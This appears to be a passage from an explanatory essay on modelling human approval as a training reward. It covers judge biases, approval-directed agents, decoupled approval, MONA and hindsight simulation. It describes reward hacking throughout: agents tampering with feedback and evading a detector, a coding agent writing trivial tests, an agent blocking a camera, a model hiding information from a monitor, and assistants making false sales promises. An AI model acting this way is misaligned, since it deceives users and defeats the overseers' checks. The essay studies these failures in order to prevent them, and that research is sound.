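Training helped most with documents and at the smaller sizes. At the largest size, the prompted model did better than the trained one on maths. Even the best overall correlation, 0.40, is modest. If both sets of ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a simulator with that correlation would put about 64% of pairs of conversations in the right order.

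The ratings were still useful as a reward. A small assistant that learned from them met 41.4% of the requirements on a set of task checklists, up from 28.8% before training. Training with rewards from a larger external judge took more than twice as much computing and reached 41.1%. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had influenced the reward, also marked the checklists.

Another version was trained to write only the rating before each message. Its ratings were closer to Gemini's estimates than the full version's, but its messages were less realistic. Developers who want a reward may therefore need a different simulator from those who want a lifelike conversation.

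### Length, order and house style

Simulated judges can agree with people most of the time and still favour features that have little to do with quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out that this bias matters more when the judge supplies the reward, because the policy may learn to exploit it instead of improving.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges and found that most favoured the longer reply, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one. When the extra length made a reply more complete, all five usually and rightly chose it, so a flat penalty on length would punish some good replies. NVIDIA's training recipe is more selective, adjusting the reward for length and adding a bonus for conciseness that depends on quality.

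*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that, without such a correction, the average reply grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words) over one RLHF run. Rescaling the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178, while the policy's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Judges also tend to favour the reply in a particular position, often the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the effect as high as 10 to 15 percentage points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers doesn't remove the preference. The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. Chi and colleagues also judged both orders, but averaged the accuracy of the two.

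A third preference is for the judge's own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this self-preference particularly worrying because it can directly undermine an evaluation's validity. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it, along with the preferences for order and length, in models that judge replies about images. In *Judging the Judges*, its strength varied from model to model. Swapping the order of the replies does not correct it, and if the judge supplies the reward in training, it could pull a policy towards the judge's style.

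Using several judges helps only if their faults differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that a judge gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. Choosing one judge over another can therefore change more verdicts than running the same judge again. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of its four judges were biased towards length and the fourth was not. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such biases.

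### Verdicts more uniform than people's

People who compare the same two replies often disagree, and a simulated judge can hide this. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by language models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. Human readers preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, though individual readers varied widely. The simulated judge preferred them almost every time. It agreed with people in 64.9% of cases on average, and its scores correlated with surface features more strongly than people's preferences did. It gave stories with shorter sentences much higher marks for being engaging.

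This exaggeration carries over into training. Suppose 55% of readers prefer one style, the judge picks it 95% of the time, and the starting model uses both styles equally. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β set to 1, the best policy uses the preferred style 55% of the time if trained on the readers' choices and 95% if trained on the judge's. Adding random answers, as AlpacaFarm did, would bring the overall rate closer to the readers' rate, but it wouldn't show which readers like which style.

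A high correlation with human scores doesn't rule out the problem. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, a simulated judge correlated better with human evaluators than they did with each other. It also overrated the best systems and underrated the worst, and *EuroExec* attributes the strong correlation to this wider spread. In a training loop like Olmo 3's, where the update depends on how far a score lies from the group's average, these exaggerated differences would also produce larger policy updates than human scores would.

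### Predicting a verdict or giving one

We can instruct a judge to pick the better reply or to predict which reply the person would prefer. A model of human judgement has to do the second. In the 8K screen example, a judge that can see the product table should pick the truthful reply as better, but predict that the customer would probably rate the false promise higher.

Developers don't always separate asking a model to predict a person's judgement from asking for its own. Olmo 3's judge, for example, gives its own verdict on helpfulness and accuracy. Naous and colleagues, by contrast, limited their simulated users' thoughts to what a real user could notice, and excluded judgements that the user lacked the knowledge to make. Their simulator is closer to a prediction, so it would probably approve of the false promise.

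For the shop, the model's own verdict would be the better reward, but it is harder to check. A judge meant to correct people's mistakes should disagree with them when they are mistaken, so low agreement with human answers could mean that either the judge or the people were wrong.

A model's stated verdict may also not be its best prediction of the human verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 64 judges with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On pairs designed to mislead judges, the probe matched human verdicts clearly better than the judges' own answers did. The models contained the information needed to agree with people even when their answers were wrong. The probe's advantage was greatest where surface features strongly predicted the human labels, and it largely disappeared when judges worked from a detailed list of criteria.

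Predicting human judgements more accurately helps only if those judgements are stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer questions they have no settled view on, and that agreement with such answers is meaningless. A language model judge that reproduces these answers passes the usual test of agreement with humans, then repeats them across a whole training run. The paper recommends checking whether verdicts change when only the wording of the question changes.

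## Choosing each action by predicted approval

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano proposed steering an AI system by predicted judgement. He imagines a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls Hugh the *overseer* and agents like Arthur *approval-directed*.

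He contrasts it with a *goal-directed* agent, which chooses actions by the outcomes it expects from them. Suppose a goal-directed shopping assistant is trying to make a sale. The shop has no 8K screen, so the reply most likely to produce a sale is the false promise. If the customer is Hugh, an approval-directed assistant drafts the same replies but predicts how he would rate each one if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh would rate a lie to himself poorly, so the assistant tells him that nothing fits.

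Hugh never spends those hours, because Arthur only predicts what he would conclude. Arthur can therefore predict what Hugh would decide if he had more time, assistants or powerful computers, and can do this for decisions too small and numerous for a real person to review. For example, Hugh could rate which line of play a chess program should explore next, as well as the move it finally makes.

Arthur, the approval-directed agent, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, the human overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. An approval-directed chess program makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when a stronger player would see that they lose.

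Christiano argues that rating actions is still far easier than rating outcomes. Hugh might have to become much wiser before he could judge a whole future, but to judge an action he needs to know only what Arthur knows. In an example Christiano gave later, Arthur has to pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given Arthur's evidence, not where it actually is. A few hours of thought are also less risky than an imagined lifetime of reflection, which could change Hugh's priorities in unexpected ways.

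### How the overseer should rate

How Hugh rates actions matters because Arthur is usually unsure what rating Hugh would give. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses.

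Christiano suggests two corrections. Hugh can rate the decision by what Arthur knew, and rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how much is at stake. If needless caution does him little harm, he might give waiting 0.995 whether or not the bridge would have held, and give crossing 1 if it holds and 0 if it collapses. Arthur now waits, because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99.

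A learned scorer fitted to comparisons doesn't provide this kind of rating automatically, because its scores don't measure how much is at stake.

### Present and future approval

An agent that tries to maximise the rating Hugh will give later can gain by deceiving him. Suppose Hugh would give 0.9 at the end of the conversation if he believed the false promise, and 0.5 if he heard the truth. The agent would lie to him. If it could, it would also pressure him or change his tastes to make him easier to please.

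Suppose instead that the agent scores each plan by what Hugh thinks of it now. Hugh might give 0.1 to the plan "tell Hugh that the screen has 8K resolution, although it doesn't, so that he is satisfied", and 0.7 to the plan of telling him the truth. The first plan includes his future satisfaction, but he objects to the lie that would produce it.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, sets out a parallel in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He starts with *wireheading*, in which an agent obtains reward by interfering with whatever produces it. An agent that tries to maximise its predicted future reward has a reason to do this. If a program computes the reward, the agent can get more of it by editing the program.

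An *observation-utility agent* solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading by judging plans with its current utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a score. The plan "edit the utility function so that it returns a million" gets a low score from the unedited function, because the plan leads to no outcome that the function scores highly. The hard problem arises when the score depends on how much a person likes the plan, because the agent may then be able to manipulate the person. Approval-directed agents deal with this in the same way, using the person's present judgement in place of the current utility function.

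Demski prefers this kind of change to punishing each form of tampering as it appears. The designers would need to know every form in advance to punish them all, while the agent keeps getting better at finding new ones.

An approval-directed agent also judges one action at a time. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's collection of doubts about the idea and replies to them, includes the point that the agent can carry out a sequence of actions that ends with Hugh brainwashed only if Hugh would approve of every step. How much this protects him depends on what counts as one action. An agent has little room to manipulate anyone in a single reply, but it has a great deal if carrying out an instruction such as "handle my finances this year" counts as one action.

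### Mistakes in the goal and mistakes in the judge

Christiano's case for approval-direction rests largely on what happens when designers make mistakes. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal has a reason to keep that goal and to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. An approval-directed agent doesn't commit early to a goal. In a situation its designers didn't foresee, it does what Hugh would approve of in that situation. It can also change its reasoning or adopt a better overseer if Hugh would approve.

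Christiano also expects milder failures. He argues that if Hugh were apathetic and rated proposals after a superficial look, Arthur would do careless work, and people would soon notice unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the approval would necessarily be deliberate. A tired overseer may approve a plan quickly because the explanation reads fluently. If developers then train the system on these approvals, it learns to produce fluent explanations, which can further weaken the overseer's scrutiny. The paper also cites research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. The full loop is a mechanism the paper proposes by combining separate findings. Even so, it shows how careless rating could lead to careless work that looks careful, and Christiano's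 argument requires people to be able to tell such work from work that really is careful.

His claim is stronger where the agent only predicts approval and nobody trains it on the verdicts Hugh gives when he is tired. Designers can then have the agent predict how Hugh would rate an action if he were alert and had hours to consider it. But they still have to model Hugh's judgement under those conditions, and the most plentiful data may come from when he is tired.

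### Whether a predictor of approval acquires a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that the predictions would be reliable when they mattered most. In Christiano's summary of the worry, a program that learns to predict Hugh may come to predict that he approves of whatever maximises some quantity. If that quantity differs slightly from what Hugh values, the program will predict that he approves of a disastrous action, perhaps one that kills him. Arthur would then act as if someone had given it the wrong goal.

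In a smaller case, the assistant shops for Hugh, who in a thousand past purchases always preferred the cheapest screen that met his requirement. The data fit both the rule "Hugh approves of honest ways to save money" and the rule "Hugh approves of whatever lowers the price". The two rules give the same predictions for those purchases, but if the assistant finds a way to pay with someone else's gift card, only the second rule predicts that Hugh will approve.

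Christiano replied that the second kind of prediction would be plainly wrong, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't approve of being killed. He imagines a system that works safely while it consults a person at every important step. It is then changed to consult the person only occasionally, at random, and otherwise to act on its prediction of the person's answer. Christiano claims that if the person behaves sensibly, the new system fails catastrophically only if the original would have done so or if it makes a prediction that is obviously and badly wrong.

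Yudkowsky answered that a prediction can be obviously wrong to a person and still be reasonable given the data. In his example, a person can see inside ten barrels, but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", which is the best guess from nine examples, but the person can see the white balls and is appalled. Yudkowsky sees such cases as the reason to keep asking real people.

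Christiano also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose Hugh has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in any given round. The most likely prediction for each round is that he says nothing, so a system that always acts on the most likely prediction would never predict an objection. Over 100 independent rounds, however, the real Hugh would have about a 63% chance of objecting at least once. One remedy is to predict the probability of an objection and stop when it passes a threshold. Christiano thought a classifier could pick out most of the instructions a person would strongly object to, even with a threshold as low as 1%.

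The simplest form of the objection is that a model shown only a customer's purchases might predict that he would approve of theft or murder. A language model simulating his judgement is unlikely to make this mistake, because it has read a great deal about both. It has read far less about situations that nobody has yet faced, so the objection still applies to those.

Better prediction would not solve everything. *Approval directed agents* concedes that Hugh may rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take that action, having predicted his rating correctly. Christiano proposes applying the same rule to the agent's reasoning. Arthur would choose each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for proposals that fool him. The regress ends at the lowest level, where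 the computer executes the next instruction.

It is unclear how to build an approval-directed agent. IssaRice records the doubt that picking the highest-rated action is still maximising a score, and that nobody has specified the mathematics of an alternative. If the best way to predict Hugh is to run a goal-directed process inside the predictor, that process could also come to control what the agent does. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

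### Imagined judges

Demski had also asked how to trust the learned model of the person, and how an agent that judges single actions can compete with one that plans ahead. In 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, returned to the idea of approval-directed agents with similar concerns. He had never believed in the training methods that Christiano later developed for them, but he thought the idea itself might be worth saving.

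Byrnes's first concern is that a learned substitute for Hugh would have to judge the plans. An AI doing many years' worth of human work would need billions or trillions of judgements, and its plans would be expressed in internal concepts that a person couldn't read. He asks what happens when the substitute's judgements differ from Hugh's.

His second concern is that Hugh may not know enough to judge an action in advance. An agent that seeks future approval can try something that Hugh doesn't understand and then show him the result, but an approval-directed agent needs a verdict before it acts. If it is inventing a new kind of nanotechnology, it may think about experiments using concepts that no living person has learned, and an accurate model of the present Hugh would be no help in evaluating them. Christiano hoped to keep improving the overseer with the help of earlier agents, but Byrnes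 doubts that this would work well enough.

He does think people sometimes work in an approval-directed way. For example, suppose Alex is proud of being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and could get it from the real Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. Alex immediately feels bad about the plan and is less likely to carry it out, even if he is sure nobody would find out.

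Byrnes thinks people keep to their standards when nobody is watching because of what he calls Approval Reward, a drive that he believes is built into the human brain. In his account, imagining the approval of someone we admire feels good in itself, and over years of real approval this grows into pride in our own character. The neuroscience is a hypothesis, but the behaviour needs less support, since most people can think of an example. Byrnes takes it as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can judge its plans by imagined approval. He doesn't claim that imagined approval always decides what people do, since other motives can outweigh it, and he says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

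The analogy is also relevant to his second concern. A physicist may take pride in acting as an admired grandparent or a religious figure would wish, though neither could have followed the physics. The physicist imagines how they would judge the honesty of the work, but assesses its technical merit alone. An AI might similarly use a model of Hugh to reject deceptive plans and its own knowledge to choose among the rest. This would require the model to detect deception in a plan it can't otherwise evaluate.

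In a discussion of the idea, Wei Dai, who has written on AI safety and decision theory, asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. A dead or fictional mentor can't object to how a student has understood the lesson, as a living one could. Byrnes replied that he was offering a case to learn from and had no plan for building such an AI, which leaves the question open. If the model is of a living person, designers can partly solve the problem by asking that person about a sample of the actions and correcting the model. That works only for actions the person can judge, so it doesn't help with the nanotechnology.

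### Rating one action and taking another

When the ratings come from the real person again, an agent acting in the world may be able to tamper with them, either by altering them before they reach the training program or by influencing the person who gives them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a change to training that removes the incentive for some kinds of tampering.

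If a person rated every action before the agent carried it out, no action could affect its own rating, but waiting for each rating is too slow for most purposes. In *decoupled approval*, the policy instead draws two actions at each step, independently and with the same probabilities. The agent carries out the first and sends the second to be rated. Training uses that rating only to make the second action more or less likely.

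Suppose an agent can either do its work or press a button that adds 5 to the next rating. Working has a true approval of 1 and pressing the button has a true approval of 0. The agent currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, it receives a rating for the action it has just taken. Work gets 1 and the button gets 0 + 5, so the agent learns to press the button.

Under decoupled approval, the agent presses the button in half of the steps, whichever action is up for rating. The average recorded rating is therefore 1 + 2.5 for work and 0 + 2.5 for the button. Tampering has raised both by the same amount, and work keeps its lead of 1. In general,

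recorded rating = true approval of the rated action + shift caused by the action taken

The two actions are independent, so the average shift in the rating is the same for every action the agent might send for rating. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the average update, because the policy's action probabilities sum to 1 and can't all increase at once. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without tampering.

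The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change it by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table shows the results on a task in which the agent has to unlock a door to reach the largest apple.

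| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the fall in tampering came from the switch to approval, before any decoupling. The approval-trained agents learned only from the rating of each action, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks and tampered only when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling then lowered the rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

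The detector's results support Demski's argument against patches. It had caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent trained without it. The agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that the approval is accurate. Because the agent considers only the current rating, the overseer has to foresee each action's long-term consequences. *MONA* (2025) describes a related method in which foresight also comes from the overseer's approval. Decoupling makes the overseer's task harder, since the overseer may have to rate an action that is never taken and imagine its results. In the experiments, a network already trained on the true reward gave the approval over roughly 100 million steps. Outside such experiments, a model of human judgement would have to supply most of the approval.

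The other assumption is that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own ratings. If pressing the button added 5 only when the action being rated was also pressing the button, pressing would get an average rating of 2.5, against 1 for work, and the policy would learn to press. If the policy pressed the button less than a fifth of the time at first, that average would be below 1 and training would still favour work. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that their guarantee might hold as long as such actions remain rare.

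The false promise in the shop is an action of this kind. A customer who has just heard that a screen has 8K resolution, and believes it, will rate a reply that repeats the claim higher than one that denies it. Drawing the two replies independently doesn't cancel that effect, because the new belief makes the customer prefer one reply to the other.

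## What the judge knows when it judges

A customer who believes a false promise of 8K resolution will rate that promise very differently a week later, when the screen has arrived without it. Developers can therefore change what a rating rewards by asking for it before the consequences, after the real ones, or after a simulation of them.

Someone who rates an action before its consequences happen has to predict them, and the action itself may influence the prediction. The false promise gets a high rating because the rater expects it to be kept.

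If the judge waits for the real consequences, it doesn't have to guess them, but some customers have to buy the wrong screen before the assistant can learn from it. The delay also gives the assistant time to affect what the judge sees. If customers rate it a month after delivery, it could learn to talk them out of checking the resolution. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related weakness in long tasks, where agents discover shortcuts because only the final state earns a reward and nothing constrains the steps in between.

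Simulated consequences are available quickly and harm nobody, and the policy may be unable to tamper with them. But the policy can still gain reward by exploiting errors or omissions in the simulation.

Two methods from 2025 respond to these problems in opposite ways. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) keeps observed outcomes out of the judgement, while reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) gives the judge simulated outcomes that the assistant's words can't alter.

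### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total of present and future rewards. In *MONA*, the policy instead chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

Approval here is the overseer's forecast of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. Training adjusts each action using only the reward for that step, so a reward at the fifth step never makes the action at the fourth step more likely.

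The method is aimed at *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Suppose customers in the shop can check the assistant's claims against a printed specification sheet. In its first message, the assistant can either ask what the customer needs or claim, falsely, that the sheets are out of date. In its second, it can either tell the truth or make the false promise. A human model gives these ratings:

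| Message | Rating |
|---|---|
| First: ask what the customer needs | 0.6 |
| First: claim that the sheets are out of date | 0.5 |
| Second: tell the truth | 0.5 |
| Second: false promise, if the customer trusts the sheet | 0.3 |
| Second: false promise, if the customer distrusts the sheet | 0.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the strategy with the higher total reward. Asking a question and then telling the truth earns 1.1, while discrediting the sheet and then lying earns 1.4, so the assistant learns the second strategy. Under MONA, the first message earns only its own rating, so the assistant learns to ask the question. The customer then still trusts the sheet, so telling the truth earns more than lying. This works as long as the human model doesn't rate the remark about the sheets above the question, even if it doesn't recognise the remark as part of a trick.

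The researchers prove a general version of this. An agent has an incentive to control something if there is a causal path from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval for the current action. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later exploit, but it still has one to influence its next approval. If the shop has no specification sheets, the false promise scores 0.9 straight away, and MONA reinforces it.

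The theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A policy might have learned to deceive before this training began, or it might take the first step of an exploit because that step earns high approval for some other reason.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still be competent. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect after the action, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future reward that a human expert would collect by taking over after the action, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert, because at each step the agent can pick the action that would leave the expert best placed, which may be better than the expert's own choice.

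### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

The researchers tested this on a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash acting as a coding agent. The agent received a programming problem in plain language and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed. A language model also scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The agent could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

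The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also reinforced the tests.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent reached a high measured score, but its programs did badly on separate tests the researchers had kept back. One problem was to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. The agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured scores were lower overall, but it did better on the separate tests.

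In another experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted it to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could earn almost twice as much by blocking the camera's view and then pushing in both boxes. For the approval, the researchers calculated how well a policy that behaved as intended would do from each position.

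The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. Another agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed that behavior. This is useful evidence because the first agent might have avoided the exploit only because it never discovered it.

They then added random errors to the forecasts. With less accurate forecasts, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, there was a range of distances agents could look ahead that was long enough for them to push in a box but too short for them to learn to block the camera. With very poor forecasts, agents were worse at avoiding the exploit than agents that received no approval at all, though those without approval had to look further ahead to complete the task.

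How far ahead an agent can safely look depends on how many steps an exploit takes. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without learning to block it. In the grid, the researchers knew the exploit in advance and could choose the horizon accordingly. The designers of a real system would have to guess the horizon and get the forecasts from people or models of human judgement, rather than calculate them from the correct behaviour.

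### Approval that depends on outcomes

In a third experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a language model to pass forbidden information from one step to the next without alerting a monitor, while MONA did not. The researchers then changed how they calculated approval. They used a separate model, which was not being trained, to complete the second step, and scored the first step based on the result.

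The agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later step, but it learned to influence the other model's decision with hidden hints. The exploit returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

The researchers rank several sources of approval by how safe they expect each to be. In the safest, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, and the researchers expect this will often be the right choice. Overseers could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. However, traders who notice a hidden exploit may predict a high reward,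 and the overseer would then approve the exploit without knowing about it. Simulated outcomes rank lower still, and real outcomes come last because using them turns the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

A model of human judgement could come to base its judgements on likely outcomes without anyone intending it. If it was trained on ratings that people gave after seeing the results, it might learn that certain opening moves tend to be followed by high ratings. It could then approve of the first step of an exploit for the same reason as the traders.

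Keeping outcomes from the overseer also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to foresee. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer forecasting the value of that move would probably have rated it poorly. Discouraging such moves would only have made AlphaGo weaker, since the rules of Go define winning exactly. In a task with a flawed reward, a similarly surprising action could be a good new strategy or a way to exploit the flaw, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

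MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within a single step. The coding agent could still have written a program that looked up the expected answer to each of its tests. The researchers argue that such exploits are usually easier to detect, and advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, where they preferred better monitoring, but they wanted it ready for systems whose exploits people could no longer catch. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the ways to address deception by AI agents.

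### Foresight value and hindsight value

The false promise in the shop needs only one step, so it calls for a different remedy. Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the assistant can influence. They define two ways to value a conversation:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the person now believes about the world

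hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate model of the world predicts

In both cases, the person acts on what they believe after the conversation, so a customer who believes the false promise buys the screen. The cases differ in whose beliefs determine how the purchase turns out.

Suppose the false promise leaves the customer 95% sure that the cheapest screen has 8K resolution. Under the shopping study's utility scores, the purchase is worth 1 if the customer is right and −1 if not, so its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. After a truthful reply, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0, so feedback based on foresight scores the lie higher.

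The outcome simulator uses the product's real features, so it predicts that the screen won't have 8K resolution. The hindsight value of the false promise is therefore −1. The truthful reply is still worth 0, so it now scores higher. In RLHS, the customer makes a decision, learns the simulated outcome and only then gives feedback. The rest of the training can stay the same, whether developers fit a scorer or use DPO.

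The simulation has to run long enough for the important consequences to appear. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after N steps, it changes the measured difference in benefit between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, stopping the simulation after 10 steps could hide a difference of up to 3.1 in total discounted reward, and stopping after 50 steps could hide up to 0.05. Simulating the first day is enough to reveal a missing feature, but the simulation would have to run much longer to reveal a screen that tends to fail after two years.

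### Satisfied customers with the wrong products

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the human and the outcomes. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them for training. Each product or service had a price and eight other features, some of which might be unspecified.

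With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The researchers compared immediate feedback with *partial hindsight*, in which the customer learns only some of the facts, such as whether the chosen product meets the requirement. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, like true utility.

| Feedback and training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
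|---|---|---|
| Immediate, reinforcement learning | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, reinforcement learning | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, yet their satisfaction was almost as high as the scale allowed. Hindsight made the average utility positive under both training methods. The 0.18 is hard to judge by itself, because even a perfect assistant would have scored 0 in the cases where no product was suitable.

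The benefits also appeared outside the shopping task. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on one set of tests for made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on shopping with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

To check the simulated customers, the researchers asked real people to compare two shops' assistants in ten scenarios, with 30 people per scenario. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. The agreement is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

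The main study had 200 participants and used Llama-3-8B assistants trained with DPO. Each participant could ask about the required feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. Returns counted as regret. Hindsight training made people's first impressions more informative. For users of the hindsight-trained assistant, satisfaction before learning the outcome did correlate significantly with true utility. When an assistant doesn't mislead its customers, their immediate approval can be a better guide to how well it serves them.

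Assistants trained with hindsight could still leave out useful information. In one example, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The customer then learned that the racks were adjustable but never learned about the cheaper model, and so had no reason to complain. The true utility of the purchase was 770/950, or 0.81.

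A more serious omission could go unnoticed in the same way. If the assistant says that nothing fits when something does, the customer leaves without buying. In the main study, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect the mistake. The researchers also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the simulated customer learns all the relevant facts. This would expose both omissions, but outside a simulation people rarely learn so much about options they didn't choose.

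### What a poor simulator would teach

RLHS doesn't need a perfect simulator. When the researchers simulated outcomes with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one, true utility after reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer.

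The shop example shows how far this protection goes. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports that the purchased screen has 8K resolution with probability q, whatever the assistant said. The false promise then has a hindsight value of

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The truthful reply gets a reward of 0, so lying gets a higher reward on average only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. Occasional random errors weaken the incentive to tell the truth but don't reverse it.

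Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If the simulator treats every expensive new screen as having 8K resolution, q is 1 for those screens, and the assistant is rewarded for making the false promise about them. The assistant can learn where such errors occur. So even when the average error rate is low, developers need to know whether the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of product or customer.

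The argument also depends on the simulator not seeing what the assistant said. A language model that reads the whole conversation before predicting the outcome might also treat the false promise as true, and its prediction would then be no better than the customer's. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt that the simulator uses to infer the state of the world.

### Choosing between the two

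Both methods try to stop a policy from profiting by influencing its judge, but they block different routes.

| | MONA | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge considers | The current step and a forecast of its usefulness | The conversation and a simulated outcome |
| What no longer pays | Preparing a later exploit | Creating false hopes that the simulation disproves |
| What can still pay | Misleading the overseer about the current step | Exploiting the simulator's errors and omissions |
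| Where it fits | Long tasks in which the agent can affect later evaluations | Advice with outcomes that are easy to simulate |

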